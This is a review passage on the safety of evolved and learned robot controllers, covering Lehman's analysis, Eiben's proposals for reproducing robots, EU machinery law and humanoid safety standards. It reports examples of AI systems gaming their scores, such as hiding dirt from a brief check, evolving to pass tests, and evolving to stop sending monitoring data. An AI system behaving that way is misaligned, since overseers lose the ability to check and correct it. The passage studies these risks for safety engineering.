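Lehman asks whether evolution has the same safety problems as the rest of machine learning. The paper uses five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016 and illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might break a vase on its way to a mess, or make new messes because it earns points for each one it cleans. It might hide dirt under a rug if a person checks the room only briefly. It might cause damage while it is still learning, or behave badly in an unfamiliar situation. Lehman finds all five problems in evolutionary computation, but leaves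 open whether evolution has safety problems of its own.

For a frozen controller, Lehman's view fits the evidence better. Evolution and reinforcement learning have both exploited faulty scores and simulators, and the same tests can reveal such exploits with either method. An engineer who writes a reward for PPO is also doing second-order engineering, since the training process produces the controller. Both methods give people less direct control over the details than hand programming does, but people can test a frozen controller for as long as they like, copy it exactly and withdraw it. Eiben and colleagues themselves contrast evolving robots with fixed products such as cars, and a robot with a frozen controller is much closer to those products.

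Their argument is much stronger for robots that reproduce. Every new robot may have a different body and controller, so tests of the parents do not cover it. Lehman similarly argues that a random change to a safe controller may produce an unsafe one. Evolution strategies that favour broad fitness peaks might reduce this risk for small changes to the controller, but would not remove it.

Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit their numbers, test each new robot before release and shut the process down with a kill switch. If testing each robot took 3,000 trials of 20 seconds, a facility that made ten robots a day would need seven test areas running around the clock. If the facility also bred from the robots that passed, the population could adapt to the test, as Ofria's organisms did.

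They consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility. They think a more realistic danger is that robots would evolve to stop sending data about their behaviour, and they suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. In 2021 they expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own to appear within a decade, so this part of their argument is about a technology that was still being developed.

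A robot that keeps learning in service falls between these cases. Its controller changes, but the robot does not reproduce or grow a new body. Safety therefore depends more on whether the controller keeps changing and whether the robot can reproduce than on whether evolution or learning produced the controller.

### What EU law requires

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives that date after a July 2026 change to the law. Until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force.

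The new Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...", as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. A safety function carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it failed. A learned system that stops a robot when a person approaches would be an example. IBF Solutions also lists a separate requirement for control systems that can work more or less autonomously and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly self-evolving.

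The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase may cover only systems that keep changing in service, or it may also cover a frozen controller whose behaviour came from training. It is also unclear whether an evolutionary algorithm counts as a machine learning approach. "Evolving" here does not specifically mean evolution by mutation and selection, so a controller is not covered just because it is called "evolved".

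A hand-written filter could perform the safety function while an evolved or learned controller controls the walking. The rule on outside assessment might not then apply to the walking controller. But if the robot's safe stop depends on that controller keeping it upright, balance is arguably part of the safety function.

Industry groups asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months, partly because the meaning of the provisions was unsettled. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. According to IBF Solutions, the industry groups dropped their request from an updated position paper in March 2026.

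Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will now apply to machines through additions to the Machinery Regulation. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so it probably excludes many evolutionary robotics experiments. For products on the market, a digital change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. A customer who re-evolves a robot's controller after buying it might therefore be making a substantial modification, but an update the manufacturer had planned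 would not count as one.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025, assumes a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power. But a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is to stand still and balance, which requires the controller to keep working.

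Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work area for a Unitree G1 with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety-rated computer sends the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. They used established standards to assess the system up to the point where the command leaves the computer. The rest of the stop depends on the robot's balance controller, for which they have no certified failure rate.

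In a Siemens reference system, the parts that detect a stop request and decide to act on it have a combined rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. That figure comes from component data and built-in redundancy. 3,000 walks of 20 seconds total less than 17 hours, and even if none ends in a failure, the robot could still fail once every five or six hours of walking. The two rates measure different kinds of failure, but they show how far ordinary robot trials are from the evidence safety engineers expect.

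ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability, whether they use legs, wheels or something else. It was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion around mid-2028. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* reports that China already has a national standard specifically for humanoids.

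Neither the Machinery Regulation's wording on self-evolving behaviour nor the stated scope of ISO 25785-1 distinguishes evolved controllers from learned ones. ISO 10218's rules for robots that work near people cover things such as stopping, speed, distance and force, and they apply however the controller was made. An engineer therefore has to show that the finished robot is safe whether its controller was evolved or learned.
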